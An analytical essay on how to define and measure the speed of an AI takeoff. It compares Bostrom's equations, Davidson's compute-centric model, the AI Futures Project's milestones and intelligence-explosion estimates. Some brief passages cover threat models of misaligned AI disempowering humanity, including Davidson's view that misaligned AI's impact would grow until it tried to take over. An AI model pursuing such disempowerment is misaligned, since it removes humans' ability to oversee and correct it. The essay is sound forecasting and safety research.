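Bostrom's book includes the constant case but not the rising one. His version of the falling case also includes outside help. He assumes that people's steady efforts double the system's capability every 18 months before it can contribute much itself. Once the system contributes as much as people do, its capability doubles in the next 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. These figures follow from the equation dI/dt = (c + I)I, where c is the constant outside effort and recalcitrance is 1/I.

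Recalcitrance could also change less sharply than it does in the table. If it rises with the square root of I, a thousandfold gain takes about 61 years when k is one year. If it rises with the tenth root, the gain takes about 10 years. Outcomes can fall anywhere between 7 and 999 years, which counts against Yudkowsky's view that self-improvement will almost certainly either stall or explode. Nobody has measured recalcitrance near the human level, so forecasters can't use the equation to determine which of these outcomes to expect.

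None of the cases in the table is fast by Bostrom's standard. If recalcitrance were constant and the thousandfold rise took three days, the system's intelligence would have to double about every seven hours. Bostrom thinks a doubling could take even less time, perhaps a few seconds, if it came from better algorithms or from hardware already available. It would take longer if the system needed new chips or factories, which people or robots have to build.

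The example also depends on "a thousand times as intelligent" being meaningful. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asks how to compare two computers when one is more powerful. If the more powerful computer calculates twice as many square roots in the same time, it might count as twice as intelligent. But if the extra power lets it predict the weather only a fixed number of days further ahead, it might count as more intelligent by a fixed amount.

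Suppose computing power doubles every year and each doubling adds one day to the length of a weather forecast. Progress is exponential if measured by the number of square roots a computer can calculate per second (1, 2, 4, 8), but linear if measured in days of forecast (1, 2, 3, 4). Whether growth is "explosive" therefore depends partly on the scale. Elapsed time avoids this problem if people can recognise the start and end events, because the number of years between them is the same on every scale. This is the main strength of Bostrom's definition, and it makes dating those two events more important.

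### When is AI "human-level"?

Because AI's skills are so uneven, it may not become human-level on any particular day. In an argument over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for example, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that the model was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition, which requires "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She argued that AI agents could beat human experts at tasks they had to complete in one go, but were less successful at long, open-ended projects because they lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. For example, she said Opus 4.5 couldn't yet run a profitable vending machine. But she didn't think the label was worth much argument, since the model was clearly "pretty general" and "pretty intelligent".

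Bostrom could reply that his baseline requires only approximate parity in general intellectual ability, not parity at every task. But then different skills have to be combined into one figure, and whether a system has reached the baseline can depend on how this is done. Suppose a system is three times as good as a person at half of all tasks and one-fifth as good at the other half. Its arithmetic mean score is 1.6 times the human level, which is above the baseline, but its geometric mean, which penalises weak spots more heavily, is only about 0.77. Judged by its weakest skill, the system is at one-fifth of the human level.

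These choices can move the same future from one of Bostrom's bands to another. In an invented timeline, AI reaches strong superintelligence on 31 December 2046:

| What counts as "human-level" | Date reached | Length of takeoff | Bostrom's band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats experts at most short tasks | January 2026 | about 21 years | slow |
| Completes year-long projects as well as people do | January 2040 | about 7 years | moderate |
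| Matches people at every intellectual task | 20 December 2046 | 11 days | fast |

The last row illustrates Baumann's point that "human-level" in this strict sense marks the end of the transition, and the first row illustrates Cotra's point about milder versions of AGI. If someone applies the label early and years pass without a superintelligence, the delay shows that the starting point was low, not that AI is improving slowly.

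The effect of a lower bar for human-level AI depends on recalcitrance. Suppose a forecaster counts AI as human-level at I = 0.5 instead of 1, and the same equations apply below the old baseline. With k at one year, constant recalcitrance adds only about eight months to a seven-year takeoff. If recalcitrance falls as k/I, the takeoff doubles from one year to two, because most of the time passes while the system is still weak. People who expect an explosive takeoff therefore have the most reason to specify its starting point.

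*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, argues that if building AGI were so momentous, people should be able to tell when it had happened. The essay predicts no sudden change in what AI systems can do or in their effects. Even after AI reaches some agreed threshold, it argues, industries will still need many complementary innovations before they can use it productively, a process that moves at the speed of people and societies.

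I think this is right about the label but doesn't do much damage to the definition.

A company's announcement of AGI may well change nothing, but Bostrom's definition doesn't require a sudden change at the human baseline. It also applies to a smooth rise, as long as someone specifies which two points on the curve to measure between. The point about industries concerns AI's effects on the world, and a system could in principle become superintelligent in a laboratory before most industries had adopted its predecessors.

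Cotra proposes replacing AGI with a more concrete milestone, a "self-sufficient AI population". This is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. In Planned Obsolescence she gives this better than even odds within ten years and thinks it possible within five. People can't easily claim that it has already happened, because the systems would have to mine quartz, make chips and repair the power grid without human help.

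The new milestone also lacks a sharp boundary. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research and robots are common, but nobody is sure whether the last few human workers are replaceable. The milestone also depends on deployment, since even a capable system would not meet it while people still build and maintain the power stations. It is therefore a poor substitute for the human baseline in Bostrom's definition. AI could become superintelligent at research while still relying on human electricians, which would put the end of the takeoff before its start.

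Helen Toner, who writes about AI policy, suggests several milestones instead of one: fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, self-sufficient AI and AI that deserves moral consideration. Toner connects each to a different consequence. For example, automated research could set off an intelligence explosion, while adaptable AI could cause massive and permanent job losses. A forecaster who cares about one of these consequences can measure elapsed time from the milestone that leads to it. Davidson similarly times the automation of cognitive work because, according to Open Philanthropy, he sees more at stake in the period when AI is below human level but already has a huge impact.

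### When is it superintelligent?

The end of the takeoff, superintelligence, is just as vague. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that it is hard to explain how "super" an intelligence has to be without naming real-world feats it should achieve. Toner also calls superintelligence a fuzzy concept, though she finds the word more useful than "AGI" because it still refers to something far beyond present systems. "AGI" had the same advantage twenty years ago, and "superintelligence" may lose it too as AI gets closer to that level.

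Bostrom's definition is stricter than most because it compares AI with all of humanity. An AI much better than any individual scientist would be superintelligent in the ordinary sense, but it might still be far below the civilization baseline. A forecaster who measures only until AI is superintelligent in the ordinary sense will report a shorter takeoff than Bostrom would.

The choice of endpoint hardly affects the length of an explosive takeoff, but it can matter more than anything else in a more gradual one. The earlier equations illustrate this roughly if k stays at one year and we assume, crudely, that matching humanity takes eight billion times the intelligence of one person. If recalcitrance is constant, the system needs about 23 years to reach that level, compared with 7 for a thousandfold rise, which moves the takeoff from the moderate band towards the slow one. If recalcitrance falls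 as k/I, going from the thousandfold rise to that level takes less than nine hours.

Eight billion is probably far too high, since people duplicate each other's work and most don't do research. Bostrom counts additional copies of a system as an increase in its collective intelligence. So if a company could run a billion copies of a human-level system on the day it finished training, most of the distance to the civilization baseline might disappear that day, even though no copy was smarter than a person. Someone who measured only the ability of a single copy would say the takeoff had barely started.

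The interval also depends on what people decide. Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers the interests of people who already exist and finds that they should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), recommends in many cases moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

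Under Bostrom's earlier definition, such a pause would lengthen the takeoff if it also stopped developers from improving the system. With the same technology, a takeoff that would have lasted ten days could take a year and ten days, and so count as moderate instead of fast. If developers pause only deployment and continue their research, the takeoff may not take any longer. Forecasters should therefore state whether they assume that developers go as fast as they can.

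### Clocks other than the calendar

Calendar time matters to Bostrom because it limits what people can do before the takeoff ends. Vojtech Kovarik's *Redefining Fast Takeoff* would instead measure the interval by how much alignment work people can do in it. An example in Bostrom's book supports this approach. If simulated people ran 100,000 times as fast as biological ones and had six months to themselves, they could spend 50,000 years of their own time working out how to control AI.

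Baumann's objection is more general. He thinks that if the whole world moved 20 times faster, clock time would no longer show how much had happened. He therefore proposes economic time, which counts each doubling of world output as about 20 years, and political time, which measures shifts in power and counts as one year the amount of change that now happens in a year.

Three invented worlds show how these measures can differ. In each, the takeoff lasts exactly two years and 1,000 researchers work on alignment.

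- In the first, they are as productive as researchers are today, the economy grows by 3.5% a year and politics changes at its usual pace.
- In the second, AI tools make each researcher 100 times as effective, which is Kovarik's figure for a world with much better programming tools. Nothing else changes.
- In the third, the researchers get no such help, but world output doubles every year and power shifts ten times as fast as it does now.

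| | Ordinary world | Better research tools | Boom and upheaval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Alignment work, in present-day researcher-years | 2,000 | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Economic time | about 2 years | about 2 years | 40 years |
| Political time | 2 years | 2 years | 20 years |

If aligning the system takes 50,000 researcher-years, only the second world has enough time. Baumann's clocks show no difference between that world and the first, and they make the third look the slowest, although its researchers achieve no more than those in the ordinary world. So a forecaster who replaces calendar time with "the amount that happens" also has to say what needs to happen.

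Economic and political time can also diverge. Baumann suggests that politics might lag behind a sudden economic acceleration, while an economic collapse could bring a great deal of political change. He also asks how long the balance of power will take to settle permanently, whether under a single ruler, through extinction or in a lasting division among many groups. He thinks this could come centuries after powerful AI, especially in economic or political time. Measured to that point, most of the transition might happen after superintelligence, where Bostrom's measure ends.

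There is still a good case for measuring takeoff in calendar time. Many of the responses that Bostrom expects in a slow takeoff, such as treaties, campaigns and the training of experts, depend on people, who don't think or negotiate faster because the economy is growing. In the third hypothetical world, a legislature has two years to deal with 20 years' worth of upheaval. The takeoff is fast for that legislature, and a measure that put its length at 20 or 40 years would be misleading.

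Calendar time is also much easier to measure than cognitive effort. A commenter on *Redefining Fast Takeoff* points out that people can greatly increase their output in a crisis, as they did in the Second World War, so nobody can predict how much alignment work they would do in a given period. The amount needed is unknown too, so the commenter expects people to ask for more calendar time, as they would have done without the new measure.

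This reply is strong against using alignment work to forecast takeoff speed, but weaker against using it to compare plans. The second world in the table gets 100 times as much alignment work done as the first, regardless of how much is needed in total. A government choosing between a six-month delay and a tool that doubled researchers' output could sensibly compare the two without knowing exactly how much work was left.

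Deciding what counts as work is a harder problem. Kovarik assumes that his simulated people fully share humanity's values, so their research can be trusted. If AI systems did most of the alignment research and nobody knew whether those systems were aligned, 200,000 researcher-years might be worth very little. One of his sample measures, the total GDP that humans produce during the interval, would exclude work by AI. It would therefore miss most of the useful work if trustworthy AI did the research, and applying it would require deciding whether simulated people count as human.

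## Elapsed time between automation milestones

Forecasters can measure takeoff in calendar time without arguing over whether an AI is "human-level" by specifying the work it must be able to do. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asks how many years will pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that could in principle be done remotely or that relies on the brain, so even a plumber's work includes some. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020.

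AI can "readily" take over a task only if organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange their work, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. A system that could keep a firm's accounts only after three years of such work would not count, however accurate it was.

The available chips must also be able to run enough copies of the AI system to replace everyone who does the task. In Davidson's simulations this rarely causes a delay, because a company that can train the system can usually run a great many copies.

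At the 20% milestone, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, which is a fifth of what workers earned when output was roughly $100 trillion and about half of it went to them. At the 100% milestone, AI could replace all human cognitive work, and Davidson thinks it could very likely disempower humanity permanently. Both milestones are hard to observe because AI can reach them without anyone using it. In 2023 he inferred from the small market for AI that it could readily automate less than 1% of tasks, but sales reflect only what customers have already adopted.

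### Davidson's model

Davidson first estimates the distance between the two milestones and then how fast developers will cover it. He measures distance in effective compute, which is the product of how efficient the algorithms are, how much computation a dollar buys, and how many dollars developers spend on the largest training run. If algorithms become twice as efficient, chips give 1.5 times as much computation per dollar and spending triples, effective compute rises ninefold.

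Tom Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though he finds anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. The evidence is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which implies a factor of about 90,000. Brain size suggests a much smaller factor, around 100. A 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 extra IQ points, so a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points if the relationship held that far. But this treats intelligence as a single scale, and AI is so much better at some tasks than others that it might automate 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest.

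There is also reason to expect a short distance, because an AI that could take over a fifth of a job without firms reorganising the work might already be close to taking over the whole job. The tasks in a job depend on each other, and firms usually need years to reorganise work before a machine can do a fifth of it.

In Davidson's first calculation, which ignores any help from AI, effective compute grows about tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. A more careful calculation, which includes several bottlenecks, gives 12 years.

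Davidson then adds the feedback from automation. At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and, from that, the share of tasks that AI can do. AI's work raises world output, which leaves more money for chips, and it speeds up research on algorithms and hardware. The next training run is therefore larger, and AI can do more tasks. Davidson also assumes that once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, the world will "wake up" to its value and invest more, so that the largest run's share of the world's AI computing power triples each year until it reaches a cap.

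The size of the feedback depends on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does half the tasks in a field, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of it, so output at least doubles. AI may also do far more of its own half than people did, but the human half then limits total output, and Davidson's best guess is that output could rise at most eightfold. If AI does a share x of the tasks, output is multiplied by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to about 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by 4 to 64, so most of the acceleration comes late.

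This feedback shortens the 12 years to about five. Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs, and their median was about three years. The median is lower partly because the typical simulation had a smaller distance to cover, and partly because in some simulations AI research was easier to automate than other work.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the draft report, gives Davidson's own probabilities, assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100. The first two columns differ in how many FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs) it would take to train such an AI with 2020 algorithms.

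| Takeoff shorter than | All cognitive tasks, 10³⁶ FLOP | All cognitive tasks, 10³¹ FLOP | AI research tasks only, 10³⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

Davidson's median estimate of the training computation needed for full automation was 10³⁶ effective FLOP. If the requirement is 100,000 times lower, at 10³¹, takeoff is faster because there is less distance between the 20% milestone and full automation. Davidson thought 10²⁷ effective FLOP would not be enough to reach the 20% milestone, so the distance could be almost nine factors of ten if full automation requires 10³⁶, but less than four if it requires 10³¹. With the lower requirement, developers would also reach the 20% milestone while the largest training run used only a small part of the world's AI chips, so they could cover much of the remaining distance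 by using more of them.

Davidson adjusted the simulation's results to get these probabilities. He added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff of less than a year, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that the model can't represent. He lengthened his other estimates by about 30% to allow for delays in collecting data, deploying AI and moving people to new work.

Davidson's model dates from 2023, and some of its inputs are out of date. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, reran it with newer data because compute and algorithms had improved faster than Davidson expected. According to the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the model originally predicted that AI would be able to do all cognitive tasks in 2040, and the newer data moved its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

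That revision concerns the date of full automation, and the length of takeoff need not shrink by the same proportion. Faster progress by itself shortens takeoff, but if developers achieved it by using a larger share of the world's chips, they have less room to increase that share during takeoff. Davidson has since worked with Houlden on whether AI could keep accelerating its own improvement without more compute, which mostly concerns the period after takeoff as he defined it in 2023.

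### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson's two milestones measure a capabilities takeoff, or how quickly AI's abilities improve. An impact takeoff is how quickly AI's effects grow in a particular area, such as the economy. He expects AI to go from being able to automate 20% of tasks to being able to automate all of them in about three years. If AI is aligned, he expects it to take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%. This would take longer because new technologies usually spread slowly, workers and firms that stand to lose will resist, and many people will hesitate to let AI make important decisions even with strong evidence that it is safe.

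But impact can also grow faster than ability. Suppose AI could automate 20% of tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2033. If firms adopt it gradually, it might do 20% of tasks in 2034 and 95% in 2044, so the impact takeoff lasts ten years. Suppose instead that the leading companies keep their best systems for their own research, and AI still does only 5% of the world's work in 2034. If they then release superhuman systems that persuade regulators and help firms reorganise, AI might do 20% of tasks by January 2035 and 95% by December, so the impact takeoff lasts less than a year.

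If AI is misaligned, Davidson expects its impact to rise faster than its ability. People's decisions would limit its effects until the AIs realised they could disempower humanity and tried to. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before some system could disempower humanity. In AI research, he expects ability and impact to rise together, because regulators interfere less there and companies gain directly from using their own systems.

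### From full automation to superintelligence

Davidson separately estimates the length of what Bostrom would call takeoff, the interval between AI that matches human professionals at all cognitive tasks and AI that greatly surpasses people at nearly all of them. He thinks it will last less than a year unless people choose to go slower. Human researchers were already doubling the efficiency of AI software about once a year. Full automation would increase the labour available for that research more than tenfold, so he expects the next doubling to take a month or less.

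Davidson therefore gives two estimates of takeoff time, three years and less than a year. If both are right, superintelligence would arrive about four years after the 20% milestone. The second estimate is less well supported. Davidson says it was not his main focus, and he acknowledges that progress might depend on expensive experiments or on training runs that take months. If every improvement required a new three-month run, for example, there could be only four successive improvements in a year, however many AI researchers were available. He still expects superintelligence within a year in such cases, so each training run would have to produce a large improvement.

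### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. Its forecasting model uses milestones that mostly describe work inside an AI company:

- An automated coder can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project.
- A superhuman AI researcher can also choose research directions and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, a skill the group calls research taste. Human AI researchers are then obsolete.
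- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An artificial superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an AI company as having an automated coder if it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone is easier to reach than its name suggests. Suppose the engineers would produce 100 units of software without AI, the AI would produce 120 without them, and together they produce 300. The company would rather keep the AI, so it has an automated coder, even though laying off its engineers would cut its output by more than half.

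A superintelligence must exceed the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. This rule is more exact than "much better than humans", but the threshold depends on how the gap is measured, so a forecaster has to choose a scale before this milestone has a definite date. If the median professional scores 50 on a test and the best human scores 80, the gap is 30 points and the threshold is 140. If the gap is measured as a ratio, the best human is 1.6 times as good as the median, and multiplying 80 by 1.6 twice gives a threshold of about 205.

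The model has three stages. In the first, AI learns to automate coding, which lets a company run experiments faster. In the second, AI acquires research taste, so it also chooses better experiments. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself. By then, more code helps less and less because computing power for experiments is limited. A fast takeoff usually requires research taste to improve quickly enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

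The group's 2025 model gives mixed results on whether this will happen. It calculates how long each doubling of AI's research speedup takes if only research taste improves. With median inputs, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% each takes at most 70% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 45 months when each is 20% longer and about 17 months when each is 30% shorter. The model also includes growth in compute, so a takeoff can continue even if doublings from research taste alone would take longer and longer.

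Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gives a median of two years from an automated coder to superintelligence in episode *50* of the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2026), with an 80th percentile of about ten years. His median from an automated coder to a top-expert-dominating AI is about 15 months. These estimates probably slightly predate the episode's publication in August, because he dates the automated coder to 2032 in the interview, and the April update moved that date to mid-2030.

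Lifland's median dates for the automated coder and the top-expert-dominating AI are three years apart, although he expects the interval to last only 15 months. This is possible because medians don't add up when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose the automated coder is equally likely to arrive in 2029, 2032 or 2042, and the next milestone is equally likely to take another one, two or six years, regardless of when the automated coder arrives. The median of the nine possible dates for the next milestone is 2035, three years after the automated coder's median date of 2032, but the median interval is two years. Subtracting one published median date from another can therefore give the wrong estimate of takeoff speed.

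In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project changed the model to include the time it takes to train a new system whenever the algorithms improve. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and very short takeoffs less likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland still expect a faster takeoff than the model does. Lifland's main reason is that the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, shortened many of the longest takeoffs for the same reason. But Halstead also gave a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks would make takeoff to the next-to-last milestone take at least six months.

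The same update clarified that all these forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, which the group had not assumed consistently before. This assumption makes it easier to see what the technology allows, but it makes the two-year figure a poor guide to what will happen if governments intervene. The AI Futures Project describes its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* as one in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, add that the countries pause at top-expert-dominating AI in the mid-2030s. The last stage would then take about five years because of this deliberate pause.

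### The choice of starting point

The timeline below shows both sets of milestones in one hypothetical future. Its dates fit Davidson's median of three years, his estimate of less than a year to superintelligence, and Lifland's two medians.

| Date | Milestone | Months to 100% automation | Months to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2032 | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | 36 | 46 |
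| October 2033 | AI could readily automate 50% | 17 | 27 |
| January 2034 | Automated coder | 14 | 24 |
| November 2034 | Superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 14 |
| March 2035 | AI could readily automate 100% | 0 | 10 |
| April 2035 | Top-expert-dominating AI | – | 9 |
| January 2036 | Superintelligence | – | 0 |

Takeoff to full automation lasts three years when measured from the 20% milestone, 17 months from the 50% milestone, and four months from the point where AI can do all AI research. The first 30 percentage points take longer than the last 50 because progress speeds up along the way. At a constant pace, the last 50 points would take five-eighths of the three years, or about 22 months.

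The choice of start makes proportionally less difference when the endpoint is later. In the invented future, superintelligence arrives 14 months after full automation of AI research, which is nearly a third of the interval from 20% automation to superintelligence. When the endpoint is full automation, the later start gives only a ninth of the interval from 20%. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses this later start, counting only the time from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence as takeoff and everything earlier as timelines. METR's takeoff therefore begins just four months before Davidson's ends. Rodriguez and Cox use "AI takeoff" for the full automation of AI research itself, which Kokotajlo's median places by the end of 2028, so their summary dates takeoff without giving it a duration.

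The order of the milestones is also uncertain. Davidson's takeoff begins when AI can do 20% of the world's cognitive work, while an automated coder only has to replace the programmers at one company. If coding is unusually easy to automate, the automated coder could arrive first. AI research would then already be moving very fast when Davidson's takeoff began, which would make that takeoff short.

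His own figures show this effect. He expects AI research to be easier to automate than the economy in general, so by the time AI could automate 20% of all tasks, it could probably automate more than 20% of AI research. If he measures from 20% to 100% of AI research alone, the period starts earlier, and his median rises from three years to five. His probability of a takeoff shorter than a year falls from 25% to 10%, although his view of how AI will develop is the same.

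Davidson calls 20% "fairly arbitrary". He rejects 5% because AI could reach it through a few isolated successes, such as driving, and 50% because AI might already be transforming the world by then. These are fair reasons to start somewhere between the two, but they don't favour 20% over 15% or 30%.

A more serious problem is that AI might automate the first 20% of tasks with methods that do little to automate the rest. Most people worked in agriculture in 1700, and Davidson thinks machines and other methods may since have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks people did then, without coming close to automating all of them. Applied to the tasks of 1700, his definition might have put the start of takeoff generations before the first computer. AI could similarly automate 20% of the tasks of 2020 with simple methods and then take decades to automate the rest. By his definition that would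 be a very slow takeoff, but the early part might feel like ordinary technical progress.

He also describes takeoff by counting backwards from full automation, which requires no starting milestone. In his simulations, the median time for AI software to double in efficiency is 2.9 years when full automation is a decade away. It falls to 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, 1.2 years when it is two years away and about ten weeks when it is one year away. World output also accelerates, though the model ignores delays in adopting AI. Counting backwards avoids the risk of choosing a starting milestone that is too early or too late, but nobody can apply it to the present without knowing when full automation will come.

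## Years of progress per calendar year

A pace multiplier is the number of years of progress, at some earlier reference rate, that a field makes in one calendar year. At a steady 5x, each calendar year brings as much progress as five years at the reference rate. Calculating the multiplier doesn't require defining when a takeoff starts or ends, so anyone who can measure progress can check it while the takeoff is still going on.

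If the multiplier is rising, total progress depends on its whole path. Suppose it starts at 1 and doubles smoothly every six months. After t years the multiplier is 4^t, and (4^t − 1) / ln 4 reference years of progress have passed. That is about 2 in the first calendar year and almost 9 in the second, for a total of 10.8. A steady 5x multiplier yields a similar total of 10 over the same two years, but in the accelerating case more than half of the progress comes in the last six months.

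### Faster than what?

A forecaster can compare the present pace of progress with a past pace, or with the pace that people would manage today without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) use the second comparison in *Takeoff Forecast*. Their multiplier is the number of weeks the leading project would need, without any AI from after 2024, to match one week of its present work on algorithms. They hold compute roughly fixed, so a bigger data centre doesn't raise the multiplier. Their guesses are 5 for a superhuman coder, 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, 250 for an AI vastly better than the best human researchers and 2,000 for superintelligence.

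The first figure is low because coding is only part of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster, but researchers still have to decide what to try next and wait for experiments to run. They admit that the numbers rest largely on intuition, and their group has since replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model.

The two baselines can give different answers. Suppose AI software doubled in efficiency every year around 2024, but by 2028 the easy ideas have been used and people working without AI would need two years for the next doubling. With AI, it takes about five months. Research is then about five times as fast as it would be without AI, but only two and a half times as fast as it was in 2024.

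METR (2025), which tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks, surveyed forecasters on whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be three times the 2018–2024 rate, or a year of progress every four months. Progress from any source counts, so a burst of spending on chips could meet the threshold even if AI had done no research. The respondents, however, thought a large acceleration in physical compute unlikely.

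Even this carefully worded question depends on judgement, because calculating effective compute requires deciding when two very different models perform equally well. METR left that decision to a hypothetical panel of experts who would compare the models' economic value.

The median probability was 20% among eight experts in AI forecasting and 8% among ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting other events. When METR asked them to assume that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' hardly changed. These medians are only a rough guide, because there were just 18 respondents and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

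### Years compressed into months

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

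The definition specifies a cause of faster progress but not how much faster progress must be. Two years of progress in eleven months (a multiplier of about 2) would fit it, and so would nine years in two months (a multiplier of 54). The paper acknowledges in a note that making the definition precise is "tricky" and leaves this to future work. Precision matters for the paper's own proposal that policymakers consider limiting how far capabilities may increase within a given period, because such a limit requires a measure of capabilities and a maximum increase.

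Their evidence starts with how much AI research has already been automated. AI systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they managed only tasks that take a few seconds. They then estimate how large an AI workforce could become. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 on a task that would take a researcher a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could match the daily work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that AI systems reach expert ability and cost no more to run than today's.

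A huge workforce produces an explosion only if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. Chan and colleagues measure this with r, the returns to research effort once AI does all the research. Each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

Historical data from three fields of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The authors average the underlying parameters, which puts r at about 1.4. They start from the recent pace, at which software alone doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the previous one. The table also shows their calculation for two lower values of r, with the other parameters unchanged.

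| Returns to research effort (r) | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | about 6 years |
| 1.0 | equally long | about 3.4 years |
| 1.4 | 24% shorter | about 1.4 years |

In the last row, the pace has risen more than tenfold by the end, so a year of progress at today's rate takes about five weeks. Over the whole period, the nine doublings amount to only 3.4 years of progress at today's rate, an average multiplier of 2.4. The same equation gives infinite progress about seven weeks after the period ends. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model breaks down there, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and computers can run only so fast.

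The top row also matters because, for two of the three fields, the 90% range for r extends well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. The estimates also come from years when compute grew rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more chips. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. Economists have tested such growth models only on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in the calculation.

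Chan and colleagues name other obstacles that the calculation ignores:

- The little data available suggests that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. Nobody knows whether they do.
- AI can check its own work quickly in mathematics or coding, but in biology it may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments.
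- Tasks that resist automation and training runs of three months or more could slow progress, as Davidson also recognised.

They conclude that an explosion is possible, and that the gains from automation are still below the threshold for one but probably approaching it. I find the case for taking the possibility seriously much stronger than the case for any particular date or speed.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by the research organisation Forethought, gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone will fit at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they will fit at least ten years of progress into one. The chances of fitting the same amounts into four months are about 40% and 10%. The paper's model assumes that full automation immediately makes progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, whereas Chan and colleagues'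 calculation starts at today's pace.

The two also count years differently. A year of progress in Forethought's model means a tenfold rise in effective compute. The nine doublings in the table multiply efficiency by 512, which is 2.7 of Forethought's years but 3.4 years of software progress at the rate Chan and colleagues use. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a commenter also objects that it does not justify its assumption about how much software can improve. If software reached its limit after two years' worth of progress, three years' worth could not happen in one year, however fast the progress was.

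### From AI research to physical technology

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of progress across technology as a whole in a few years. One section is titled "A century in a decade", which would be an average of 10 years of progress per calendar year. At that pace, the progress made in the nearly twelve years between the first satellite and the first Moon landing would take about 14 months.

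This tenfold pace means something different from the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation. A year of AI research at the recent rate greatly changes what AI systems can do, whereas batteries and spacecraft usually improve only a little in a year. The more important difference is that a laboratory can improve its algorithms tenfold without anyone building anything new.

Ajeya Cotra's proposal in Planned Obsolescence separates the two by counting only physical technology. Her reference rate is the average pace of discovery and improvement over roughly the last 20 years in fields such as computer hardware, materials, industrial chemistry and robotics. She supposes that in mid-2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields, and asks how many years of progress the fields would then make per calendar year. She draws a curve for each of three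 views.

On the fast view, AI that automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology hardly speeds up during that time, so the curve stays almost flat. The curve then rises steeply as the new AI develops technologies in months, weeks or even days that would have taken people centuries.

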